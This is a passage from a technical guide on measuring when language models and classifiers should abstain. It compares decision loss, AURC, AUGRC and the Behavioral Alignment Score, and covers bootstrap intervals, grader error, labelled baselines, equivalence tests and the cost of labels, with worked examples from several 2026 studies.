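Ferrer judges a system's loss by dividing it by the loss of the best system that ignores the input and always makes the same decision. For a language model, one can divide by the loss from answering everything or the loss from answering nothing, whichever is lower. This is a stricter test than Ferrer's, because answering everything still uses the model's answers. The normalised loss here is 0.525/0.825, or 0.64. If a wrong answer carried a loss of 30 and the operator kept the same threshold, the loss would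 be 2.15, compared with 1 for never answering. A normalised loss above 1 usually means that the threshold is wrong, since the system could match either policy with a threshold low enough to answer everything or high enough to answer nothing.

The same average works for systems with more actions. In Ferrer's example of a brain scan, the patient either has a tumour or doesn't, but the doctor can operate, send the patient home or order more tests. Each combination of condition and action has its own loss.

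### Area under the risk–coverage curve

Researchers often compare confidence scores without choosing a threshold. They sort the test answers from the highest score to the lowest and calculate selective risk for the top answer, the top two, the top three and so on. Plotting these values against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, and their average is the area under it, or AURC. A lower AURC is better. If five answers are, in order, right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC is about 0.20.

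*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes rejecting more cases as lowering selective risk, but this holds only if the score ranks errors below correct answers. In the PubMedQA audit above, withholding a fifth of the answers raised selective risk.

AURC weights every coverage equally, although an operator uses only one. It also heavily weights errors at the top of the ranking, because they raise selective risk at every coverage. Among 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider this excessive in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Their alternative, AUGRC, averages across coverages the share of all cases that are both answered and wrong. Decision loss multiplies this same share by the cost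 of a wrong answer. In AUGRC, an error in first place counts only twice as much as one in the middle. Switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six data sets.

Neither average can replace the loss calculated with the operator's own penalties. Suppose two scores each rank ten answers, two of which are wrong. Score A ranks the errors first and last, and score B ranks them fifth and sixth. Each abstention adds 1 to the loss.

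| Measure | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Lowest loss if a wrong answer costs 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Lowest loss if a wrong answer costs 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Score A has twice the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) of the other score, and lower is better. But when a wrong answer adds 3 to the loss, score A gives the lower decision loss, because the system can withhold the answer ranked last by confidence and accept the one confident error.

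*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) defends AURC because coverage, unlike an ROC curve, shows how many cases will need costly further handling. It also proves that, for two models with the same accuracy, one is better everywhere on the risk–coverage curve exactly when it is better everywhere on the ROC curve. These are good reasons to plot the curve, but they don't tell an operator what to do when two curves cross, as the curves for scores A and B do.

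### The Behavioral Alignment Score

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) averages over penalties for wrong answers instead of over coverages. Its Behavioral Alignment Score uses a risk threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering gains points on average only if the probability of being right exceeds *t*, the break-even confidence.

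A system that follows its stated confidence *s* answers at every threshold up to *s* and abstains above it. Adding up its points over all thresholds gives

right answer: ∫₀ˢ 1 d*t* = *s*

wrong answer: −∫₀ˢ *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t* = *s* + ln(1 − *s*)

At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.90 and a wrong one scores 0.90 + ln 0.1, or about −1.40. At 99%, the two scores are 0.99 and −3.62. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, and a system that never answers scores 0.

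If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *s*, the expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*), which is highest when *s* equals *p*. An answer that is 90% likely to be right scores 0.67 on average if the model says 90%, 0.64 if it says 80% and 0.53 if it says 99%. A model therefore does best by reporting its confidence honestly, and overconfidence lowers its expected score more than underconfidence does.

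Wu and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on SimpleQA, medical exam questions (MedQA) and competition maths (AIME). All twelve scored below 0 on SimpleQA and above 0 on MedQA. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula, shows what each model would have scored if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence for every answer. Doing this requires no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

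| Model | Test | Accuracy | Score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MedQA | 92.1% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | MedQA | 91.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 | MedQA | 80.8% | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| GPT-oss-120b | AIME | 75.0% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | AIME | 11.7% | −5.06 | 0.01 |
| Mistral Medium | SimpleQA | 20.2% | −1.26 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SimpleQA | 19.4% | −2.97 | 0.02 |

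The good scores on MedQA mostly reflect accuracy. GPT-4o's stated confidence did no better there than a constant confidence level, and Phi-4's did worse. GPT-oss-120b's stated confidence did better than a constant on AIME, but the margin of error is 0.22.

The score can distinguish between models that look similar on older measures. In the last two rows, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium have nearly the same accuracy, calibration error and AURC on SimpleQA, but Llama scores far lower because it was close to 100% confident in more of its wrong answers.

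Recalibration on 1,000 labelled questions raised Llama's score from −2.97 to 0.02, which only matches the constant baseline. Asking the model for three candidate answers with probabilities, and using the most probable one, raised the score to −0.25 without any labels, which is still worse than never answering.

An operator can't see three important things from the score alone. First, the score weights all values of *t* equally, so half the weight falls where a wrong answer causes less than twice the loss of an abstention, and only a tenth where it causes more than ten times the loss. An operator with a loss ratio of 5 needs only the result at *t* = 0.8. Wu and colleagues also give a version with adjustable weights, and shifting the weight towards high thresholds lowered GPT-4o's AIME score from −5.1 to −13.6.

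The result also depends on where confidence is capped. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, which makes the lowest possible score −8.2. A cap of 99.9% would make it −5.9. The choice of cap can change the average a lot for a model that often claims to be certain.

Finally, the score penalises errors in the scale of a model's confidence that a threshold could fix. The model described at the start, which gives 99% confidence to right answers and 98% to wrong ones, would score −0.97 at 50% accuracy, even though abstaining below a threshold between the two values would remove every error.

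### Varying the cost of abstaining

The loss from an abstention is often the least certain figure, so the operator should compare policies over the whole plausible range of that figure. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of *c*, a policy's average loss is the share of questions it answers wrongly plus *c* times the share on which it abstains. Each policy's average loss is a straight line when plotted against *c*, and the best policy changes where the two lowest lines cross.

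Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, where they used Qwen3.6-27B as a judge to pick the better of two answers. Each decision combined four calls, one for each combination of two prompts and two answer orders. The system chose an answer only if that answer got more votes than any other verdict, and otherwise abstained. They ran this voting rule at temperature 1, where the model samples randomly, and at temperature 0, where it is nearly deterministic.

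At temperature 0, wrong decisions fell by 12.8 percentage points and abstentions rose by 14.7. The share of right decisions fell by 1.9 points, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would prefer temperature 1. The change in loss is

−0.128 + 0.147*c*

which is negative as long as *c* is below 0.872. On these estimates, temperature 0 is better unless an abstention costs nearly as much as a mistake.

The evidence is weaker than the estimate suggests, because the test had only 40 items. Feng and colleagues calculated a 95% band that holds for every value of *c* at once, and it supports temperature 0 only when *c* is below 0.165, or when a wrong decision costs more than about 6 times as much as an abstention. At a ratio of 5, the estimated saving is still large, at about 0.10 per decision, but the band doesn't rule out a loss. (The band is cautious, since it also covers another temperature and another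 voting rule. An operator who had fixed one cost and one comparison in advance would get a narrower interval.)

### A benchmark with free review

Leaving out the loss from abstaining can make a system look almost perfect. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tests ordinary classifiers, not language models, on 15 data sets with rare events such as fraud. Conformal prediction gives each case a set of plausible labels. If the set contains exactly one label, the system decides. Otherwise, it sends the case to a person. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed event as a loss of 10. In the main results table, the paper's preferred method has a mean loss of 0.021 per case, compared with 0.340 for a classifier that never defers. The 0.021 includes no loss for review, although the method sent 71.9% of cases to a person.

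The paper's formula adds a penalty for each review, but the table doesn't state its size. The paper lists the penalties it tried as 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table must use 0, because even a penalty of 0.1 per review would add 0.072 to the loss, more than three times the reported total. The next table adds the missing penalty to the published figures and includes the trivial policy of sending everything to review. As in the paper's formula, the reviewer never makes a mistake.

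| Policy | Sent to review | Cost, review free | Cost, review at 0.2 | Cost, review at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 0% | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| Conformal sets, separate limit for each class | 38.3% | 0.143 | 0.220 | 0.335 |
| Preferred method | 71.9% | 0.021 | 0.165 | 0.381 |
| Send everything to review | 100% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 |

When human review adds no loss, the preferred method is worse than sending every case to a person. When each review adds a loss of 0.2, the preferred method is the best of the four, and at 0.5 it is worse than never deferring to a person.

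Singh and colleagues do report a mean cost of 0.313 when review is paid, at a price of 0.5. This result can't come from the same system, because reviewing 71.9% of cases at that price would alone cost 0.36. The method may have deferred less when review was expensive. The baseline also changes, from 0.340 in the table to 0.510 in the text. The saving is 39% relative to 0.510 and 8% relative to 0.340. Deferral may well be worthwhile on these data sets, but the 0.021 figure is not evidence that it is.

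### Intervals, ties and small accepted sets

Two policies tested on the same cases share the same easy and hard questions, so the operator should put an interval on the difference between their losses. A paired bootstrap does this as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of test cases with replacement, as large as the original set.
2. Calculate both policies' losses on that sample and subtract one from the other.
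3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

In the 1,000-question example, withholding answers in the 50% group lowers the loss by 0.30 compared with answering everything. The paired interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.38. If the operator had tested the policies on two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.44. Pairing gives the same precision with about a third as many cases.

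If the test includes several runs of each question, the bootstrap should resample whole questions rather than individual runs, because repeated runs give little information about new questions. Feng and colleagues compared how much two judge models' verdicts depended on the wording of the prompt. The interval for the difference excluded zero when it accounted only for randomness between calls, but just included zero when it also accounted for the choice of items.

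The bootstrap fails when the system's accepted answers contain no errors, because every resample is also error-free and the interval for selective risk runs from 0 to 0. The 3/*n* rule gives a sensible upper limit instead. Estimates from small accepted sets are noisy even when there are one or two errors. One error among 50 accepted answers is a selective risk of 2%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. The left end of every risk–coverage curve is calculated from such small sets, so a sharp rise or fall there may come from a single answer.

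Tied scores cause a different problem, especially with stated confidence, which tends to repeat a few round numbers. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers share the top score of 95%, and 60 of them are wrong. To report selective risk at 30% coverage, the software has to pick 300 of the 600. If it picks them in file order, the measured risk can range from 0%, when the right answers are listed first, to 20%, when the wrong ones are. The correct figure is 10%, the average over all possible orders. An operator who uses a plain threshold can't choose 30% coverage, because the threshold accepts either all 600 answers or none. The test should therefore report only the coverages that the threshold can produce.

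The frozen policy should also include a rule for tied votes, because that rule can reverse a result. When Feng and colleagues broke two-against-two ties with a coin flip instead of abstaining, the effect of temperature 0 on accuracy changed from −1.9 points to +8.0.

### Wrong labels and lenient graders

A test measures loss against its labels, and for free-text answers these often come from another language model. Suppose the grader passes a share *a* of wrong answers and fails a share *b* of right ones. If the true error rate is *e*, then

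measured error rate = *e*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *e*)*b*

The table applies this to the four policies from the 1,000-question example. The lenient grader passes 20% of wrong answers, and the strict one fails 5% of right answers.

| Policy | True loss | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.825 | 0.660 | 1.034 |
| Withhold the 50% group | 0.525 | 0.460 | 0.709 |
| Withhold the 50% and 85% groups | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.720 |
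| Answer nothing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The lenient grader has the same effect as reducing the loss for a wrong answer from 5 to 4, so it favours systems that answer more and makes abstention look less useful than it is.

The strict grader makes answering everything look worse than answering nothing. It also nearly reverses the order of the two middle policies, and would reverse it if it failed more than about 6% of right answers. Failing even a small share of right answers distorts the results a lot, because most accepted answers are right. If 1% of accepted answers are wrong and the grader fails 2% of the right ones, about two-thirds of the apparent errors are right answers.

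To correct for this, a person can check a random sample of the grader's verdicts, estimate *a* and *b*, and solve for the true rate:

*e* = (measured error rate − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

The sample should cover accepted and withheld answers separately, because graders may make more mistakes on difficult questions. It should also cover each model being compared, because a grader may be more likely to accept mistakes it would make itself. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade SimpleQA answers, including GPT-4o's own. People agreed with all 200 of the verdicts they checked, but by the 3/*n* rule up to 1.5% of verdicts could still be wrong.

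### What the withheld answers would have been

An operator who saves and labels withheld answers can easily count the value lost to abstention, but someone testing a vendor's system from outside sees only the answers it gives. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats the withheld answers as missing data and defines a system's counterfactual score as the average score it would get if it could not abstain.

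An outsider can estimate this score under two conditions. First, the test cases must be independent of the training data, so that for any given question, whether the system abstains gives no further information about whether its answer would have been right. Second, the system must have some chance of answering every question.

An ordinary threshold breaks the second condition, because it always withholds answers below the cut-off. An outsider who saw 735 right answers, 65 wrong ones and 200 abstentions could only conclude that the model's accuracy without abstention was between 73.5% (if every withheld answer were wrong) and 93.5% (if every one were right). Testing more questions of the same kind would not narrow this range.

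Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors require vendors to give the system a small, agreed chance of answering questions it would normally decline. If it released a random 10% of the answers it would otherwise withhold, the auditor would see about 20 of the 200 and count each as ten. If 10 were right, the estimated accuracy would be 83.5%, but the 95% interval would still be wide, about 79% to 88%, because so few answers were released. Releasing them adds no loss on test questions, because nobody acts on the answers. In live use it would add about 0.03 to the loss per question.

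In practice, the auditor may have to estimate the chance of release. Choe and colleagues combine that estimate with a prediction of how well the system would do on each question. In simulations with 2,000 cases, their 95% intervals missed the true difference between two classifiers about 5% of the time, the intended rate, when both estimates came from flexible models, but every time when they came from simple linear models.

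The missing answers matter when someone may eventually use them, for example if a driver doesn't respond when a car's system hands back control, or a hospital has no radiologist free to read a scan that the software declined. A customer may be trying a free version that abstains before deciding whether to buy a paid version that doesn't. An auditor may want to know whether a system that predicts reoffending is biased in the cases it passes to a judge. The operator also needs the missing answers to decide whether to lower the threshold, which would release them, but can decide whether to raise it using only the answers the system already gives.

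If a competent person handles every abstention and the threshold stays fixed, decision loss can be calculated without knowing whether the withheld answers were right. Rewarding a system for withholding wrong answers can favour the worse system. Choe and colleagues compare two classifiers that each answer 60 of 100 cases. Classifier A makes 2 errors and withholds 32 right answers, while classifier B makes 4 errors and withholds 24 right answers. An older measure by Condessa and colleagues, which gives credit for each wrong answer withheld, gives B a higher score than A, 0.72 to 0.66. But A has the lower decision loss however errors and abstentions are weighted, because both classifiers abstain equally often and A makes fewer errors.

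## Comparing against baselines built from labels

An operator with labelled cases can use them to measure a language model's loss, but could also use them to train a classifier to replace the model, or an abstention rule to decide which of the model's answers to withhold. The classifier and the trained rule are both labelled baselines, meaning comparison systems built with known correct answers. Comparing the language model with the classifier shows whether the model is worth using for the task at all. Comparing a label-free abstention rule, such as a threshold on token probability, with the trained rule shows what the operator loses by not labelling. A model can perform much worse than a classifier because it misapplies the categories, even if no trained rule would improve on the label-free rule's choice of which answers to withhold.

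### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both systems should have the same:

- test cases, since one sample may be easier than another;
- penalties for wrong answers and abstentions, with the cost of model calls included;
- permission to abstain, because a threshold lowers the loss of a classifier as well as that of a language model;
- category definitions, if people wrote any for the annotators.

Matched coverage is necessary only for testing which rule is better at choosing what to withhold. Choosing which system to deploy requires comparing their losses, with each system at its own best threshold.

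An evaluation that compares a system that has labels with one that doesn't can't give both the same number, so it should report how many labels each system used for training, prompt examples, calibration, and choosing among models or prompts. The last count is easy to omit. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, built systems from 500 training labels, used another 376 to 1,000 to choose among candidates, and reported the total as 876 to 1,500.

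### Routing IT tickets

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) compares trained classifiers with prompted language models on 47,837 support tickets in eight categories, such as hardware, access and storage. The loss is 0 for sending a ticket to the right queue, 1 for leaving it to a person and 5 for sending it to the wrong queue. Gupta used 33,486 tickets for training, 4,784 for calibration and 9,567 for testing.

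The simplest classifier was logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs. The most accurate was DistilBERT, a small text model that Gupta fine-tuned on the training tickets. Gupta also gave four language models the category names, once without examples and once with three examples per category, and each model returned a category with a stated confidence. To save money, Gupta tested the language models on 1,000 of the test tickets. The classifiers' accuracy on those 1,000 was within 1.6 points of their accuracy on the full test set.

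| System | Accuracy | Loss, answers everything | Loss, with abstention | Tickets answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.7% | 0.763 | 0.472 | 70.5% |
| DistilBERT | 87.7% | 0.615 | 0.396 | about 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 24 examples | 47.7% | 2.62 | 0.981 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 24 examples | 45.9% | 2.71 | 1.000 | 0% |

At these costs, the break-even confidence is 80%, but the best threshold for logistic regression on the calibration tickets was 0.60 because the model's probabilities were too low. On the test tickets, the model was right about 85% of the time when its score was between 0.60 and 0.70, and about 73% of the time when it was between 0.50 and 0.60. The threshold cut wrong routings from 15.3% to 3.5% of all tickets. About 40% of the withheld tickets would have gone to the wrong queue, twice the share needed to make withholding worthwhile.

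Gupta recalibrated the language models' stated confidence on 500 labelled tickets and applied the break-even threshold of 80%. With seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt, every ticket then went to a person. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, routed 19 of the 1,000 tickets, all correctly. DistilBERT had 87.9% accuracy on the same 1,000 tickets.

No abstention rule could have closed this gap. With a perfect confidence score, Haiku would have routed the 477 tickets it got right and withheld the other 523, for a loss of 0.523, which is still worse than logistic regression with an ordinary threshold. Without revision, a model's lowest possible loss is its error rate times the loss for abstaining, so with the values used here a model needs at least 60.4% accuracy to match DistilBERT's 0.396. An operator can check this before working on a confidence score.

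GPT-4o-mini with examples is a real case of calibration without discrimination. Its stated confidence was 100% for every ticket, so recalibration cut its calibration error from 0.54 to 0.02 but left its AUROC at 0.5.

Gupta also used agreement as a confidence score, measured as the share of systems in a pool that chose the same category. With a pool of the eight prompted versions, AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.77, better than stated confidence in seven of eight cases. Adding logistic regression to the pool raised AUROC every time, by about 0.10 on average. The larger pool needs no labels to score a new ticket, but one of its nine votes comes from a classifier trained on 33,486 labeled tickets. Calling the score label-free would therefore credit the language models for what the labels contributed. An operator who has that classifier would also do better to route the tickets with it.

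Gupta acknowledges that the comparison was unequal. The classifiers learned from 33,486 labels, while the language models saw at most 24 examples and no definitions of vague categories such as "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project". The models were also small or old for May 2026, when Gupta did the main runs: Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. In one setting, Llama lost 15% of its answers because it ran out of tokens before giving a category. The costs are illustrative, but logistic regression with a chosen threshold beat both answering everything and answering nothing in 14 of the 16 cost combinations Gupta tried. The study shows that classifiers trained on many labels beat language models given little more than a list of category names, but it doesn't establish how a current model with proper definitions would do.

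### Definitions and newer models

Šuppa and Kopčan took 46 test sets from published language-processing papers and replaced each paper's system with Jev, a newer decision model. Decision models return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. Šuppa and Kopčan quoted the papers' own label definitions in the prompts and gave Jev no labelled examples.

Jev matched or beat the published system on 12 of the 46 test sets. It did so on all 8 where that system had not trained on the task's own labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had. (They deliberately included hard tasks, so a random sample might look better for Jev.)

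The most common cause of a shortfall, on 18 of 34 test sets, was that annotators followed a convention the label's name does not state. In one hate-speech data set, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label in its literal sense, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) similarly found that prompted models did as well as trained ones on sentiment but mostly trailed them on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines.

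Labels can therefore carry information that nobody has written down. Writing it down helps only a little. When Šuppa and Kopčan added 65 sentences stating such conventions to the prompts, scores rose by 2.5 points on average. Using 500 training labels to search for better questions raised scores by 14.4 points.

On tasks with plainer categories, newer models come much closer to these baselines. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested models on 150 kinds of customer request. A fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier had 95.3% accuracy and Jev had 91.3%. Gemma-4-31B, a generative model with no task labels, was not significantly worse than DeBERTa. With a threshold chosen on held-out labels, Jev could answer 93% of the requests with a measured error rate of 4.9%. Requiring 90% confidence that the error rate was at most 5%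 reduced coverage to 53%. Even a model that needs no training labels therefore benefits from a large calibration set.

### One operating point or a curve

Trained classifiers and decision models both return probabilities, so an operator can make them more cautious by moving a threshold. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested how much this matters when a model checks legal citations. Each of 5,314 passages from US court opinions cites a case, and the model must pick the holding (the legal point the case decided) for which the court cited it. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the correct answer.

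When the right holding was missing, Jev picked a wrong one 30% of the time, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of six generative models, and 86% for GPT-4o-mini. But Jev also answered "none" for 26% of the passages that did contain the right holding, compared with 4% for Gemini. Over all passages, Jev and Gemini each gave a wrong citation about 18–19% of the time, and Jev caused about six times as many unnecessary reviews. At these settings, Jev has the lower loss only if a wrong citation is at least 20 times as bad as an unnecessary review.

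Demir's curves show how raising or lowering a decision model's threshold on the probability of "none" trades missed cases against unnecessary reviews. Gemini returned only its chosen option, so it has a single operating point, and a law firm could not adjust it to get fewer wrong citations. But at the same rate of unnecessary reviews, Gemini did better than all four decision models, recognizing 62% of the passages with no right holding, compared with 58% for the best of them, pplx-decider.

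The generative models have a single point partly because Demir did not ask them for their confidence in the main test. Stated confidence or agreement between samples would have given them a curve too, though perhaps a coarse one.

An operator can also make Gemini more cautious by adding another model. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% and unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. This lowers the loss if a wrong citation costs more than about 1.1 times as much as an unnecessary review. If it costs more than about 6 times as much, sending every passage to a lawyer is better still. (These ratios follow Demir in counting a review as free when the right holding really was missing.)

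### Learning to abstain without labels

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tested whether labels improve the abstention rule itself. They used six Llama and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and short factual questions, 700 for development and 700 for testing. Their procedure was as follows:

1. The model answers each development question. Its confidence score is the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer.
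2. For the label-free version, the researchers replace the answers with the lowest scores by "I'm not sure". For the labelled version, which follows R-Tuning, they replace the wrong answers instead. The remaining answers stay as the model wrote them.
3. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers.
4. They adjust the label-free version until it answers roughly as many test questions as the labelled one, and another model, Gemma 2 27B, judges the answers.

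The last column of the table adds the loss for the label-free version if a wrong answer costs 5 and an abstention 1.

| Model | Wrong, no abstention | Wrong among answers, labelled | Wrong among answers, label-free | Answered, label-free | Loss, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% | 0.93 |
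| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% | 0.98 |

The label-free version had lower selective risk for five of the six models, but the two versions' 95% intervals overlapped for all six. Asaria and colleagues conclude that the model's own confidence can replace labels, though they note that they only failed to detect a difference and did not prove equivalence.

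This result warrants caution because the accepted sets are small, from about 56 answers for Qwen3 1.7B to 266 for Llama 3.1 8B. The labelled rule is also a weak baseline, since Zhang and colleagues found that R-Tuning did worse than a plain threshold on the original model. Its labels also came from matching the answer's text to a reference. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that labels that require strict agreement with a reference err mostly by marking correct answers as wrong. Such labels would have taught the labelled version to abstain on some questions it could answer.

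Neither version would be very useful at a cost ratio of 5. With Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, the label-free version did worse than never answering, and even with Llama 3.1 8B it saved only 7%. Deploying the method would still require some labels to choose the cut-off.

Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all items were confident errors, which the method could not flag. This figure must come from a more permissive setting than the one in the table, where wrong answers make up at most about 7% of all questions. It still shows how common these errors become if the operator wants higher coverage. The training also reinforces them, because the label-free version learns to repeat every answer that scored well, right or wrong.

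A result from Demir favours labels. He trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 legal passages, one to reproduce Jev's probabilities and the other on the correct answers. The copy trained on Jev's probabilities separated passages with and without a right holding with an AUROC of 0.78, almost the same as Jev's, and its accuracy was 63.8%. The copy trained on labels reached an AUROC of 0.89 and an accuracy of 74.9%. Each copy was trained only once, but the difference is large, and the label-free copy had no way to learn more than its teacher, Jev.

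### How to test for equivalence

Tests with less data have wider intervals, which are more likely to overlap. For Qwen3 8B, each version answered roughly 133 questions, so the data are compatible with the label-free version's selective risk being anywhere from about 12 points lower to 7 points higher. Intervals can also overlap when the difference is significant. For example, if one system gets 20% of 400 answers wrong and another gets 26.5% of a separate 400 wrong, their 95% intervals overlap, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

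To show that two systems are equivalent, a researcher has to show that any difference is smaller than some stated margin. The standard method, called TOST (two one-sided tests), takes as its starting assumption that the systems differ by at least the margin. As *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains, this shifts the burden of proof, so a small test can no longer pass just because it is small. For two abstention rules, it works as follows:

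1. Before the test, choose the margin *m*, the largest difference in loss that would not affect the decision.
2. Run both rules on the same questions with exactly the same coverage.
3. Calculate the difference in loss for each question and use a paired bootstrap to get a 90% interval for the average. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at 5% each.)
4. If the whole interval lies between −*m* and +*m*, the rules are equivalent within the margin. If it extends past either limit, the test has not shown equivalence.

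A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on English and Korean puzzles with a margin of 10 points. Four showed a significant difference between the languages, of up to 4.8 points, but all 12 passed the equivalence test. The result depends on the margin. Šuppa and Kopčan set theirs at 1 point and could not establish equivalence between Jev and the published system on any of their 46 test sets, although Jev had matched or beaten the published score on 12 of them.

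Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed. If *d* is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two systems is wrong,

*n* ≈ (1.64 + *z*)² × *d* / *m*²

where *m* is the margin as a share of all questions. Singh sets *z* to 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing when the systems are truly equal. Because both one-sided tests have to pass, the usual value is 1.28, which requires almost 40% more questions.

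Suppose two abstention rules each answer 20% of questions and get a fifth of those wrong, and half of each rule's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong. Each rule then gives a wrong answer to 4% of all questions, and the questions where only one rule is wrong also make up 4% of the total. With a margin of 1 percentage point of all questions, which is 5 points of selective risk, the test needs about 3,400 questions, whereas Asaria and colleagues had 700.

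### What to report

Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None stated a margin in advance, and none came with the individual answers for the tasks in question. Besides the figures that any test of decision loss needs, a comparison with a labelled baseline should report:

1. whether close copies of the test cases appear in the training data. Gupta found a near-duplicate in the training set for 7.1% of test tickets, then checked with a split that kept similar tickets together and found almost the same accuracy;
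2. the category definitions that each system received;
3. the number of labels behind each system, including any that went into a component such as Gupta's ninth vote, and who or what produced them;
4. both systems' selective risk at matched coverage, if the comparison is between abstention rules;
5. the equivalence margin, the paired interval and the number of cases on which only one system was wrong. In Singh's data, 145 pairs of models had identical accuracy, but 128 of those pairs were right on different questions;
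6. the published answer and score for every case, so that others can apply their own costs.

### When labels pay for themselves

Buying labels is worthwhile if

number of future cases × reduction in loss per case > number of labels × price per label + cost of training and upkeep

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) measured how many labels a trained model needs before it clearly outperforms Jev, which needs none, and the number varied enormously between tasks.

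| Task | Categories | Labels for DeBERTa | Labels for fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Question types | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| User requests (HWU64) | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| User requests (CLINC150) | 150 | not reached with 14,939 | 500–2,500 |

Labels help most where the prompted model is weak, as on hate speech, and where there are few categories to learn. With only 100 labels, DeBERTa was 76 points behind Jev on CLINC150, because a third of the categories had no training example. The result in the last row depends on which categories the models could choose from. Iqbal and colleagues offered only those closely related to the right one. When Rafe and Das offered all 150, DeBERTa with the full training set was clearly ahead. The Qwen result on CLINC150 disappeared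 when the labels used to choose the model counted toward the same budget.

The price of labels depends on who produces them. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for $416, about 8 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled them for a tenth of a cent each. However, a classifier trained on a model's labels tends to copy the model's mistakes.

Suppose an abstention costs the IT department $4 of a person's time. Leaving every ticket to a person then costs $4 per ticket, and logistic regression with its threshold reduces this to about $1.89. At 8.3 cents per label, all 47,837 labels would cost about $4,000 and pay for themselves after about 1,900 tickets. If each label took $4 of an expert's time, they would cost about $191,000 and pay for themselves after about 91,000 tickets. According to Gupta, a large company gets tens of thousands of tickets a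 month, so even the expensive labels could pay for themselves within months, not counting the cost of training and upkeep.

Buying labels is harder to justify when the gains are smaller. Suppose an operator could buy 2,000 labels at $4 each to improve an abstention rule that will handle 100,000 cases. To cover the $8,000 cost, the improvement would have to save at least 8 cents per case, or 0.02 of the cost of an abstention. A margin of 0.02 is also sensible for an equivalence test, because a smaller difference would not justify buying the labels. But for the two rules in the equivalence example, with a loss of 5 for a wrong answer, proving equivalence within that margin would take about 21,000 labelled test questions. That is about ten times as many labels as the operator was trying to avoid buying, so it makes more sense to act on the estimated losses than to wait for proof.

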